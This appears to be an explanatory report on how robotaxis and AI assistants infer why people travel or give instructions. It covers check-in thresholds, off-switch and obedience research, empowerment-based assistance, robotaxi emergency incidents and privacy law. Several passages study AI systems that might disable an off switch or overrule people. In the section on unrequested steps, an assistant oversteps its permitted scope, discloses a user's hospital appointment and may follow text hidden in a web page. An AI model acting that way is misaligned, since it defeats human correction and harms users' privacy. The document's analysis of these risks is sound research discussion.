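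The remote assistant's check-in is a question of this kind. Its value is 55p − 5 and the value of diverting is 125p − 25, so the two are equal when p is 28.6 per cent. The company should leave the passenger alone when p is below 9.1 per cent, check in when it is between 9.1 and 28.6 per cent, and divert at once when it is higher. At 25 per cent, diverting would be better than doing nothing, but checking in first would be better than either.

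The car can often ask without losing any time. The routes to the main and emergency entrances are probably the same until the last few hundred metres, so the car can set off and ask on the way. Horvitz recommends something similar, which he describes as doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose. Asking on the way works less well if the passenger may need an ambulance at the roadside, since driving on could delay treatment.

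Besides taking time, asking "Are you having a medical emergency?" may alarm a nervous patient on her way to a scan, or reveal something private to the colleague beside her. If the car asks on every hospital trip, regular passengers will stop listening. Ta and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Choi (2025) that treats clarification as worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds the burden of asking.

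The car should word its question so that the answer helps it choose between the actions it might take. "Would you like the emergency entrance?" does this without making the passenger explain herself. "Would you like me to go faster?" doesn't, since all three passengers would say yes. The car would learn more by asking "Why are you going to the hospital?", but that question is intrusive, and most of the possible answers would not change the route.

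If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is appropriate for a calendar program, but a taxi passenger may be silent because they are too ill to answer. Suppose 40 per cent of passengers in an emergency fail to answer, compared with 5 per cent of the others, who may be asleep or wearing headphones (these figures are also illustrative). Silence then raises the probability of an emergency from 16.1 to 60.6 per cent, and the car should divert.

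The same reasoning applies to the user who tells her assistant at five in the morning to cancel Friday's meetings. In the earlier example, she had a 69.8 per cent probability of being ill. If telling her colleagues that she is ill would gain 10 points when true and lose 40 when false, the assistant should be at least 80 per cent sure before doing so, and here it should ask first. She is plainly awake, so a short question is little trouble. If she doesn't reply, the assistant can still cancel the meetings without giving a reason.

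### Why an uncertain machine should let people stop it

A check-in leaves the decision with the passenger. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have its own reason to leave a decision to a person. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows this value although the robot doesn't, and being off is worth 0.

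If she always chooses what is better for her, the robot never loses by waiting. When the action is good, she allows it, and when it is bad, she prevents it. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is

Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

where E is an average and P a probability. Taking the diversion to the emergency entrance as the action, U is 100 in an emergency and −25 otherwise, so

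Δ = min(100p, 25(1 − p))

At 16.1 per cent, waiting for her decision gains 16.1 points. At 92.4 per cent, it gains only 1.9, because the car would almost always have done the right thing anyway. If the car were certain, waiting would gain nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine's incentive to accept correction comes from being uncertain about what people want and treating their decisions as evidence of it. A robot that treated the off switch as a random hazard would have no such incentive.

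The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever trip she is on. At 16.1 per cent, waiting for her decision still beats doing nothing unless e exceeds about 43 per cent. At 92.4 per cent, the car does better by diverting without her permission if e exceeds about 2 per cent. So a confident machine has a reason to overrule people who are only slightly unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, they say a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

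They model mistakes much as Baker and colleagues do, assuming that people seldom err when much is at stake. This assumption suits someone choosing between similar routes, but it overestimates the judgment of the woman who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion even though her life is at stake.

In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excessive uncertainty did more harm when more actions were available. A taxi that disregarded the 92.4 per cent figure would be easy to stop but would waste time asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first signals a preference, and the robot uses that signal to estimate the value of its action. If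 the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The game also assumes that the robot gets information only from the person. A real taxi has a camera and a microphone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself. Their argument gives designers a good reason to make a car represent its uncertainty accurately, but passengers still need a stop button that works whatever the car has concluded.

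### The case for doing as told

A simpler policy is to follow the passenger's instructions. The car doesn't need to estimate probabilities, and she can predict what it will do. The policy also respects her right to change her mind, even if she is a frightened patient asking to go home.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a blindly obedient robot with one that uses a person's orders to work out what she wants. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and comfort, and only the person knows the weights. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is

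Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the order]

This Δ is zero for a robot that always follows orders, since it can do no better than the person giving them, so a robot has to disobey to gain anything. Milli and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the weights. For such a robot, Δ is positive unless the person is perfectly rational, and the more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains.

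However, the proof requires a correct model. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with extra features disobeyed less than they should have but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had followed orders.

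Milli and colleagues' proof shows why a missing feature is so damaging. Suppose a taxi considers only speed and comfort, and rates the main entrance 1 on both, the side gate 0 on both, and a back gate −1 on both. No pair of weights makes the side gate the best of the three. If the weights add up to more than zero, the main entrance scores highest. If they add up to less than zero, the back gate does, and if they cancel out exactly, all three tie. So however often the passenger asks for the side gate, the taxi will never conclude that it is the best choice, because its model has no feature for "my relatives are there".

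They propose testing for this by having the robot obey every order for the first few rounds while it checks how often its own method would have led to the same action after a single order. With the method they recommend, the two should nearly always match. If they don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, a trial period of ten orders greatly reduced the harm from missing features and had no long-run downside when the model was adequate.

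Their model assumes that the weights stay the same between rounds, so the robot can learn from a person's earlier orders. But a hospital trip may have a new purpose each time, which strengthens the case for obedience. Milli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on general grounds. They argue that robots should eventually judge when to follow an order, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

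The best objection to obeying is the case of the woman with chest pain who asks for the main entrance by mistake. But the car could follow her instruction while telling her where the emergency department is and offering to go there. This gets most of the benefit of disobedience as long as she can hear and answer. Once she can't, the car no longer has a current instruction to follow, only the one she gave before she collapsed.

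Assistants raise the stakes of both guessing and following instructions literally. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, warn that the more autonomy an assistant has, the more room there is for accidents from badly specified or misinterpreted instructions. In the Friday meetings example, an assistant that follows the instruction literally may cancel a call the user wanted to keep. That is usually easier to fix than wrongly guessing that the user has been bereaved and telling other people.

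### Helping without guessing the goal

If guesses about purpose are often wrong, a system could try to help without making any. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that increases a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much her actions can affect what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between her sequence of actions and the state they lead to:

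empowerment(s) = max I(actions; final state | s)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. If every action has a definite result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states they can reach within a fixed number of steps. In base 2, someone who can reach four states has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach eight has 3.

Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person walking to a goal on a grid. In one version, four heavy blocks surrounded the person, and only the assistant could move them. The table shows the results of 100 trials with each assistant.

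| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal worked better when the list of goals was short and accurate. With a wrong or very long list, it failed about half the time, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block. As with the nurse whose purpose was missing from the taxi company's list, a confident wrong guess did more harm than no guess.

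Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site that the computer assistant couldn't see. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary assistant and 33 per cent of the time with one that also received a reward for empowerment. This reward was based on a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of positions the craft could drift to in ten random simulations. When the researchers gave the reward too much weight, the assistant kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

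The hospital trip can fail in the same way. Suppose the taxi reaches a junction where it can still go to the emergency entrance, the main entrance, the pick-up bay or back home. The passenger has 2 bits of empowerment there, and none once the car turns into a one-way lane to the emergency entrance. A taxi designed only to maximize her options over the next few minutes would wait at the junction. The delay would be harmless for the woman collecting relatives but could be fatal for the one having a heart attack. The main risk of the approach, according to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), is that empowerment can conflict with what the person wants, because pursuing one goal often means giving up others.

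A longer view helps, because a passenger who dies has no options at all. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a measure that counts future power as well as present power. They start with C(g), the probability that a person would attain goal g if she had it, reduced for delay. Her power is then

power = log₂ [sum over every possible goal g of C(g)²]

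Squaring C(g) favors goals that she can reliably attain. Two goals that she is certain to attain give her 1 bit, while four goals that she has a 50% chance each of attaining give her 0 bits. The calculation also accounts for human error, so a system using it would avoid offering her so many choices that she picks badly.

A taxi built on this measure would have a strong reason to get a dying passenger treated. It would need to infer that she was ill, but not why she was travelling. This is probably the best argument for the approach in vehicles, since a camera can detect collapse more directly than a reason for travelling. The measure does less to distinguish the other two trips, because a car waiting outside gives both passengers an extra option, although only the woman collecting relatives needs it.

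Heitzig and Potham also derive when such a system should ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each exchange multiplies the value of getting what she wants by 0.99. Their formula gives a score of 0.891 for obeying at once, 0.964 for asking her to confirm once, and 0.958 for asking twice, so one confirmation is best. After that, the system obeys, because otherwise she could not attain the goal. For the frightened passenger who wants to go home, this means asking, "Are you sure?" and then turning round. But the measure also discourages giving people the means to harm themselves, and it is unclear which consideration would outweigh the other.

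Their work so far is theoretical, and they list some worrying possibilities, such as a system that misleads people about one another's behaviour because this improves the overall outcome. They also suggest a compromise in which the system starts ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them. Du and colleagues likewise want to combine empowerment with goal inference. That seems sensible for the taxi, which could keep every entrance within reach while the probability of an emergency is low and commit to one entrance when that probability passes the threshold.

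*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant completes the longest stretch of text to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, then leaves the next real decision to the programmer. A personal assistant could likewise draft the Friday meeting cancellations, which are nearly the same whether the user is ill, travelling or bereaved, and leave her to decide on new dates and what to tell her manager.

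None of this protects people other than the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user on small grids that also contained a bystander. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than when the assistant acted at random. This happened in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts for assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment, and in 49 to 96 per cent for those trained on inferred goals. The 96 per cent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps and did so whenever the bystander got in the way.

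A taxi that waits in an ambulance bay to keep its passenger's options open makes the same mistake. When Yang and colleagues trained assistants on the combined empowerment of user and bystander, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted user and bystander equally and note that nobody knows the right weights. A taxi company could avoid part of this problem by fixing some rules, such as keeping ambulance bays clear.

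### One reply for everyone who might ask

An assistant usually can't check who is writing to it or why. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a message, and choosing the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to harm others. Claude can fulfil other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm or the benefits are large.

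For the taxi, this means imagining 1,000 passengers who say, "Take me to the hospital, quickly." In the illustrative figures, about 161 are having an emergency, 482 have an appointment and 357 are collecting relatives. Diverting all of them would gain 161 × 100 points and lose 839 × 25, a net loss of 4,875. Checking in with all of them would gain 161 × 50 and lose 839 × 5, a net gain of 3,855. Dividing these totals by 1,000 gives the same values as before, so for a single trip the method is equivalent to the action threshold.

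Thinking about the whole group is still useful, partly because it encourages a designer to look for a reply that suits everyone. The car could say, "I'm going to the main entrance. If you need emergency care, say so and I'll take you there." This offers the patient help without requiring anyone to answer a question. Similarly, an assistant asked about chest pain and heart traces can first say to call an ambulance if this is happening now, then explain the diagnosis. The man sitting beside his father sees the warning immediately, at the expense of a few seconds for the student revising for an exam.

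It also makes the designer consider how people will respond to the policy. If saying "chest pain" made the taxi break the speed limit, some passengers who were late for a flight would say it. A smaller share of the people saying it would then be having an emergency, and a rule that was worthwhile at first might later do harm. Diverting to the emergency entrance is much less open to abuse, because it is of little use to anyone who isn't ill.

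The method can wrongly lump together people whom the system could tell apart. Some of the thousand passengers who say "quickly" are visibly in pain, and the best policy for them is different. A designer should therefore imagine everyone who would produce the same evidence, including what the camera shows and what the passenger has said so far, not just everyone who would use the same words.

### Breaking traffic rules in an emergency

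A human driver with a dying passenger might decide to speed whatever the result of the calculation, but the law gives him little explicit permission to do so. In Great Britain, section 87 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 lifts speed limits for vehicles in use for fire, ambulance or police purposes when the limit would hinder that use. California's Vehicle Code has similar exemptions for authorised emergency vehicles. A private car or taxi carrying a sick passenger doesn't ordinarily qualify under either law.

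The driver may still have a defence. English courts recognise "duress of circumstances", which can excuse someone who broke the law to avoid death or serious injury, if he acted reasonably and proportionately. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said he had driven only because his wife threatened to kill herself if he didn't, and the Court of Appeal held that the jury should have been allowed to consider this defence. The defence depends on what the driver reasonably believed and whether he had an alternative, and calling an ambulance is often one.

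A car can't plead such a defence, so its designers have to settle the matter in advance. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking one, it must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, such as a safe stop. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which allows for occasional breaches but doesn't authorise deliberate ones.

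California's 2018 regulations were more flexible. They required manufacturers to certify that their driverless cars were designed to follow the Vehicle Code except when the safety of the occupants or other road users required otherwise. A lawyer could argue that this exception covers a passenger having a heart attack, but it more naturally covers crossing a line to avoid a crash. None of these three sets of rules expressly allows an automated car to speed because its passenger is ill.

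## What happens when the inferred purpose is wrong

A taxi company can call an ambulance whether or not its cars may legally speed. Calling takes little effort, and a passenger who has collapsed can't do it herself. Company rules therefore often require staff to call 911 when a passenger doesn't respond, even though most of these passengers turn out to be asleep.

### Sleeping passengers

Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles interior designer, fell asleep in a Waymo on the way home from a birthday party. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, a remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

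Austin's police and firefighters call these incidents "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said the city recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months there, and that only about 3 per cent of them end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials also said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco has not released a figure. Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis* describes an earlier letter in which city agencies complained of three 911 responses to "unresponsive" passengers who were asleep in vehicles run by Cruise, another robotaxi company.

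If 3 in every 100 call-outs lead to hospital, there are about 32 needless call-outs for each needed one. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, calling every time makes sense only if missing an emergency is at least 32 times as bad as sending a crew to someone who is asleep.

That seems easy to accept if every passenger taken to hospital would otherwise have died, but some would presumably have recovered without the call. If only one in ten would have come to serious harm, about 3 calls in 1,000 prevent it, and a miss has to be more than 300 times as bad as a needless call-out to justify calling. A needless call-out can also be serious, because a crew attending a sleeping passenger can't go to a heart attack across town. The 3 per cent figure is also imprecise. If it means three people out of 99, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.6 per cent, and the break-even ratio, without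 the one-in-ten assumption, from about 160 down to 11.

Hospital transport is an imperfect measure of emergency. A crew may treat a diabetic passenger's low blood sugar at the roadside, or a passenger with a real problem may refuse to go. A crew may also take a very drunk passenger to hospital as a precaution. Austin-Travis County EMS says emergencies make up only 14 per cent of its regular work and necessary medical care over 70 per cent, so someone can need a crew without being in an emergency. The transport rate also leaves out sick passengers when nobody called for help.

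The company decides when to call, but the city pays for the crew. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Los Angeles Times that this arrangement removes much of a company's incentive to solve the problem itself. Passengers may not object either. Kasendar paid only his original $8 fare and said the episode made him more likely to use Waymo. A company that considered only its own interests and its passengers' would therefore call in some cases where the city would think an emergency too unlikely to justify sending a crew. Charging companies for needless call-outs would discourage such calls, but too high a charge would make staff hesitate to call for a passenger who really had collapsed.

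Better evidence would help more. In the earlier illustrative example, silence raised the probability of an emergency from 16.1 to 60.6 per cent, because few healthy passengers failed to answer. Late at night, many more healthy passengers will be asleep. If they failed to answer as often as passengers having an emergency, silence would leave the probability at 16.1 per cent.

A passenger's breathing is more informative than their silence. Patterson said that when a remote assistant can't confirm breathing, Austin's dispatchers respond as they would to a possible heart attack. A sensor that reliably detected breathing could therefore spare the city many of its most urgent responses. It wouldn't rule out an emergency, since someone who has had a stroke or taken an overdose may still be breathing. The company could first send its own employee to knock on the window, but a passenger in cardiac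 arrest might die before the employee arrived.

### Births on the way to hospital

In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to the University of California's medical center in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times, citing NBC News, reported that the vehicle detected "unusual activity", but Waymo credited its remote support team with detecting the activity, calling the rider and contacting 911, in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Baby born in a Waymo in San Francisco, autonomous vehicle company says*. Har reported that Waymo declined to explain how the vehicle detected that something was wrong.

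According to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025), staff learned that the passenger was having a baby by calling and asking her, and they contacted 911 while the car drove on. Software may have drawn their attention to the cabin, but none of these accounts shows that it recognised labour, or even a medical problem.

An alert for "unusual activity" works much like the check for a missing purpose in the example of the nurse's early-morning trip. It can detect that something doesn't fit an ordinary ride but can't identify what is happening, so a person then has to ask. This is a sensible way to handle purposes that nobody thought to list. But most unusual events in a taxi aren't emergencies, so an alert sensitive enough to catch every birth would also catch arguments, spilled drinks and people changing clothes.

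The recognition also came late. The passenger knew when she set out that she was going to hospital to have a baby. If the app had asked whether anyone would need medical help on arrival, staff could have been waiting at the right door. The car reached the hospital before the emergency services reached the car, so driving to the destination she had entered worked well enough. Continuing to the entered destination would have been a bad response if she had gone into labour on the way to the airport.

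Waymo has confirmed at least one other birth, in Phoenix. Two births that ended well don't show how often its staff miss an emergency, and robotaxi companies don't publish figures on emergencies during rides. A missed emergency may not even appear in the company's own records. If a passenger with chest pain gets out at the main entrance and collapses in the lobby, the trip is recorded as completed.

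David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, argues that the company's cars can be safer in an emergency than an ordinary taxi, whose driver may not know what to do. That is plausible once trained staff are on the line. Before then, a taxi driver has the advantage of being in the car and may hear that something is wrong without any alert.

The passenger can also call for help herself, if she can find out how. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. On one ride the car slowed down so much that Deng panicked and wanted to get out. She couldn't see an emergency button, but eventually she found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver then stopped the car, and nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong.

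The two researchers then inspected the safety features of the cars they rode in. One safety video told passengers to press a button to release the door in an emergency, while the sign on the door said to pull the handle twice. Cars run by Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the researchers found nothing in the cars explaining it. One interviewee could not find an emergency button and said the ride began without an introduction to emergency procedures.

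All 18 interviewees were between 19 and 29, so the study provides little evidence about older passengers, who are more likely to have a heart attack and may find the screens harder to use. But Deng struggled even though she was healthy, and a passenger in severe pain would probably do worse. A large button and a spoken reminder at the start of each ride would be cheap to add, though neither would help someone who has lost consciousness or who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

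### When an unsure car stops

If an automated car can't continue safely, it normally slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. The idea is that a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue that this treats safety too narrowly as avoiding collisions, because a stopped car can block a road that other people urgently need. Their evidence is publicly reported incidents, including about ten robotaxis that stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, and several in Austin that pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked traffic.

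The case that best supports them occurred in Austin on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting. The Austin Chronicle reported that a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street about eight minutes after the first 911 call and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Minutes later, four or five Waymos held up ambulances at a junction nearby. Police and firefighters tried to wave them through for several minutes, over several cycles of the traffic lights. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials said the first blockage didn't affect patients' care.

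Tandon and colleagues collected these incidents to illustrate a problem, so the collection can't show how often stopping is the wrong choice. Some of the cars should have stopped sooner, such as one that drove away from police officers and others that drove through emergency scenes into fallen wires. Moving can also be worse than staying put, as in another of their cases, where an automated car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had already hit. The incidents support improving cars' judgement about when and where to stop more than they support making cars stop less.

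None of the incidents they list involves a passenger who falls ill, but the same argument applies. Suppose the woman with chest pain is six minutes from the hospital and the nearest free ambulance is ten minutes from the car. Stopping would delay her treatment by at least four minutes. If the ambulance is only three minutes away, stopping is better, provided the car stops where the crew can reach it. The car can't compare these times alone because it doesn't have the ambulances' locations. A remote assistant can call 911 and ask for them while the car keeps driving towards the hospital.

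Moving a car after it has stopped can also be difficult. *Automated vehicles* (2026) analyses what a remote operator should do with a stopped car. On a hard shoulder, the risk of staying is only slightly above the accepted level, so the operator can leave the car there without immediately deciding what to do next. In a traffic lane, the operator may have to choose between an unacceptable position and an unacceptably risky move. If a passenger is having a heart attack, even waiting on the hard shoulder could kill them, though the same wait would be tolerable if the car had stopped because of a faulty sensor.

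Remote staff are the usual safeguard against these errors, but one of their two main limitations is that they may not know they are needed. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that Waymo's remote assistants answer requests the driving system sends when it meets something difficult, such as a construction zone, and don't drive the cars themselves. If a passenger is dying in a car on a clear road, the system has no driving problem to report, so someone has to notice the emergency in another way.

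The other limitation is that many cars may need help at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. According to the AI Incident Database, so many Waymo cars requested remote confirmation that the delays added to the gridlock. City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, they called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in one case emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes. In a filing to a state regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which automated vehicles directly affected its fire department's response.

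A queue can form quickly when many cars send requests at once. For example, if 20 assistants each need two minutes per request, they can handle 600 an hour, which is ample when requests are spread out. But if 1,000 cars send requests at the same time, the last one waits an hour and 40 minutes. The company could put passengers' emergencies first, but only if it can tell which requests come from cars with a sick passenger.

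EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas has responded with new rules that will require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Such plans can still fail in an emergency. Austin expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergency scenes, but on 1 March the closed area was much smaller, and Waymo was slow to set it up.

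Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from people with authority over the road. This would have helped in Austin, where the officers' hand signals had no effect. But it would also give strangers a new way to control the car. A car that pulled over for anyone in a high-visibility jacket would be easy to rob, so it would need to check who was giving the order.

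### False claims of urgency

Passengers could deceive a car too, if claiming to be ill brought some advantage. At present, they have little to gain from lying to a robotaxi. Deng and He's interviewees couldn't choose another route or a faster driving mode, although one wanted the car to drive faster when he was in a hurry and more smoothly for an elderly or pregnant passenger. If companies offer such choices based on the reasons passengers give, some will lie to get what they want.

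Suppose an app lets people tick "medical emergency" when they book a trip to the hospital. Ticking the box moves them up the queue for a car and sends the car to the emergency entrance. As before, 50 trips in 1,000 are real emergencies, and diverting gains 100 points in an emergency and loses 25 otherwise. The other figures in the table are also illustrative.

| | At first | After people learn that it brings a car sooner |
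|---|---|---|
| Emergency passengers who tick the box | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Other passengers who tick it | 10 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Probability that a claim is true | 80% | 17.4% |
| Average value of diverting | 75 points | −3.3 points |

The claim becomes unreliable even though the patients behave as before. Once about 17 per cent of the other passengers tick the box, the probability that someone who ticks it has an emergency falls below the 20 per cent threshold for diverting. The car should then no longer divert on the claim alone, and honest patients lose the benefit because other passengers lied.

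The simplest safeguard is for the box to trigger only help that is of little use to anyone who isn't ill, such as directions to the emergency entrance or a call for an ambulance, without changing the rider's place in the queue. Some people who are ill would wait longer for a car, but anyone who needs one that urgently should usually call an ambulance instead, and the app could offer to do that.

Companies could also charge people for false claims, as they already do for mess. Waymo's cleaning fee is $50 if passengers report their own spill and $100 if the next passenger finds it, which rewards honesty. But a spill stays visible, while chest pain may have gone by the time anyone checks. A fee would also penalize a passenger who mistook indigestion for a heart attack, and might discourage her from reporting chest pain the next time, when it could be a real one.

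Intent2Drive's accuracy could also fall considerably if passengers exaggerated because they knew that sounding desperate would make the car overtake sooner. The volunteers who described their situations to Luo and colleagues could not get a faster ride by exaggerating.

### Steps nobody asked for

An assistant can infer a purpose correctly and still do too much about it. Suppose a woman asks for a taxi to the hospital at two o'clock. Her assistant reads the clinic's letter, rightly concludes that she is going for a scan, and helpfully books the taxi to the east wing. Then it moves her three o'clock meeting, tells the organiser that she has a hospital appointment, and cancels her dinner because the letter says patients may feel tired. She wanted to keep the appointment private and go to the dinner.

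The assistant wrongly treated her purpose as permission for anything that might serve it. Each extra step also depends on another guess, such as whether she minds the organiser knowing. If, for illustration, each guess has a 90 per cent chance of being right, five independent guesses will all be right only 59 per cent of the time. Asking more questions may not prevent this, since some language models invented more goals after asking.

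It is often hard to tell from a record of an assistant's actions whether this is what happened. If an assistant sends a message without permission, it may have inferred an aim and pursued it too far, misread the instruction, or followed text hidden in a web page. The action looks the same in each case, just as the firefighter's rescue didn't reveal her motive. An investigator would need to find out what information the assistant had and what it would have done without that information, for example by running the task again without the clinic's letter.

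Permission given in advance matters here. The remote assistant who called 911 for Kasendar also took a step he hadn't requested, but company rules provide for such calls. OpenAI similarly requires an assistant to stay within an agreed scope when it sends messages or spends money. But the scope can't cover everything, and a user who allows her assistant to "manage my calendar" may not have considered whether that includes telling other people her reasons.

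Within the scope, an assistant can take reversible steps first. It can hold the taxi, draft the message to the organiser and mark the dinner as a possible clash, then leave the rest for the user to approve. However, a step may be reversible for the assistant but not for other people. The assistant can easily return a meeting to its original time, but two colleagues may have filled that hour by then. Once the organiser learns that the user was going to hospital, the assistant cannot undo the disclosure.

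Asking the user to confirm an action helps if the prompt says what the assistant will do and she reads it. The assistant should ask "Tell the organiser you have a hospital appointment?" rather than "Update your meeting?", which omits the detail she would object to. Someone who has already approved many harmless requests that day may approve the next one without reading it, so the assistant should ask for confirmation only before steps that are hard to undo or that reveal new information to someone. A developer has to decide in advance which steps those are, but the same message may be harmless if sent to one colleague and damaging if sent to another.

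### Harm from a correct guess

Even when the system infers the purpose correctly and takes only the steps the passenger wants, the inference can harm her if it reaches her employer, insurer or family. Weekly trips to a cancer clinic suggest an illness, and trips to a mosque every Friday suggest a religion. Repeated visits to a criminal defence lawyer suggest legal trouble, though the passenger may be a witness or the lawyer's accountant.

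In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Kochava, a company that sold location data from mobile phones, alleging that buyers could use the data to trace people to places of worship, addiction clinics and shelters. In one example, the commission traced a phone from a women's reproductive health clinic to a particular family house. A robotaxi company could identify a passenger more easily, since it already has the customer's account and often takes her to her front door. It may also have video of the ride.

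European law restricts inferences about sensitive personal facts, even when the inferences are wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal facts such as a person's health or religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. It has a separate rule for criminal convictions and offences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly, such as the published names of officials' partners, which could disclose sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A self-driving taxi that wrongly infers that a passenger is having a heart attack may therefore still be processing health data.

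It is less clear how far this extends. Almost any trip to a hospital hints at illness, and a taxi company couldn't operate if it had to treat every hospital address as a medical record. An exemption is much harder to justify for a system that labels the trip "emergency, chest pain" than for one that stores only the address.

Two of the GDPR's exceptions would let the company process health data on the hospital trip if the passenger explicitly consents, or if processing is necessary to protect her life and she is incapable of consenting. The second exception clearly covers a passenger who has collapsed, but not one who is grimacing and could still answer a question. A camera that looks for chest pain also has to examine every passenger, including those who aren't in danger. The company would therefore probably need consent before the ride, and a passenger who refused should still be able to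 travel.

American privacy rules vary by state. California treats precise location as sensitive and lets consumers limit how a business uses it, though the business may still use it to provide the service they asked for. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further by covering location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get health care, as well as health information that an algorithm infers from other data.

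Deng and He's interviewees were mostly unconcerned about being recorded in the car. Several thought they had little privacy left to lose, and one wrongly believed that the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing. They worried more about leaks, and one asked whether staff could look into any car at any time. Another said he wouldn't say anything private in a robotaxi. That precaution is reasonable, but it leaves the car without the best evidence of a passenger's purpose. A woman with chest pain who expects the car to record her may not mention the pain until she is very ill.

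A designer can reduce the risk by storing what the car should do but not why. "Use the emergency entrance" is enough to direct the car, and the software can discard the inference that the passenger is having a heart attack when the trip ends. Intent2Drive instead records the passenger's purpose and condition so that an engineer can inspect them. The company could let the passenger see and correct that record during the ride, then delete it, but the destination would still be on the receipt.

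Deleting everything would also make the other failures harder to fix. A city needs totals to judge whether the company calls too often, and these can omit names. But the company needs details of individual cases to learn which signs distinguish sleeping passengers from missed emergencies, and these details are hard to make anonymous. Removing the mother's name from the record of the San Francisco birth, for example, would do little to hide her identity from anyone who knew she had taken a Waymo to the hospital that night.
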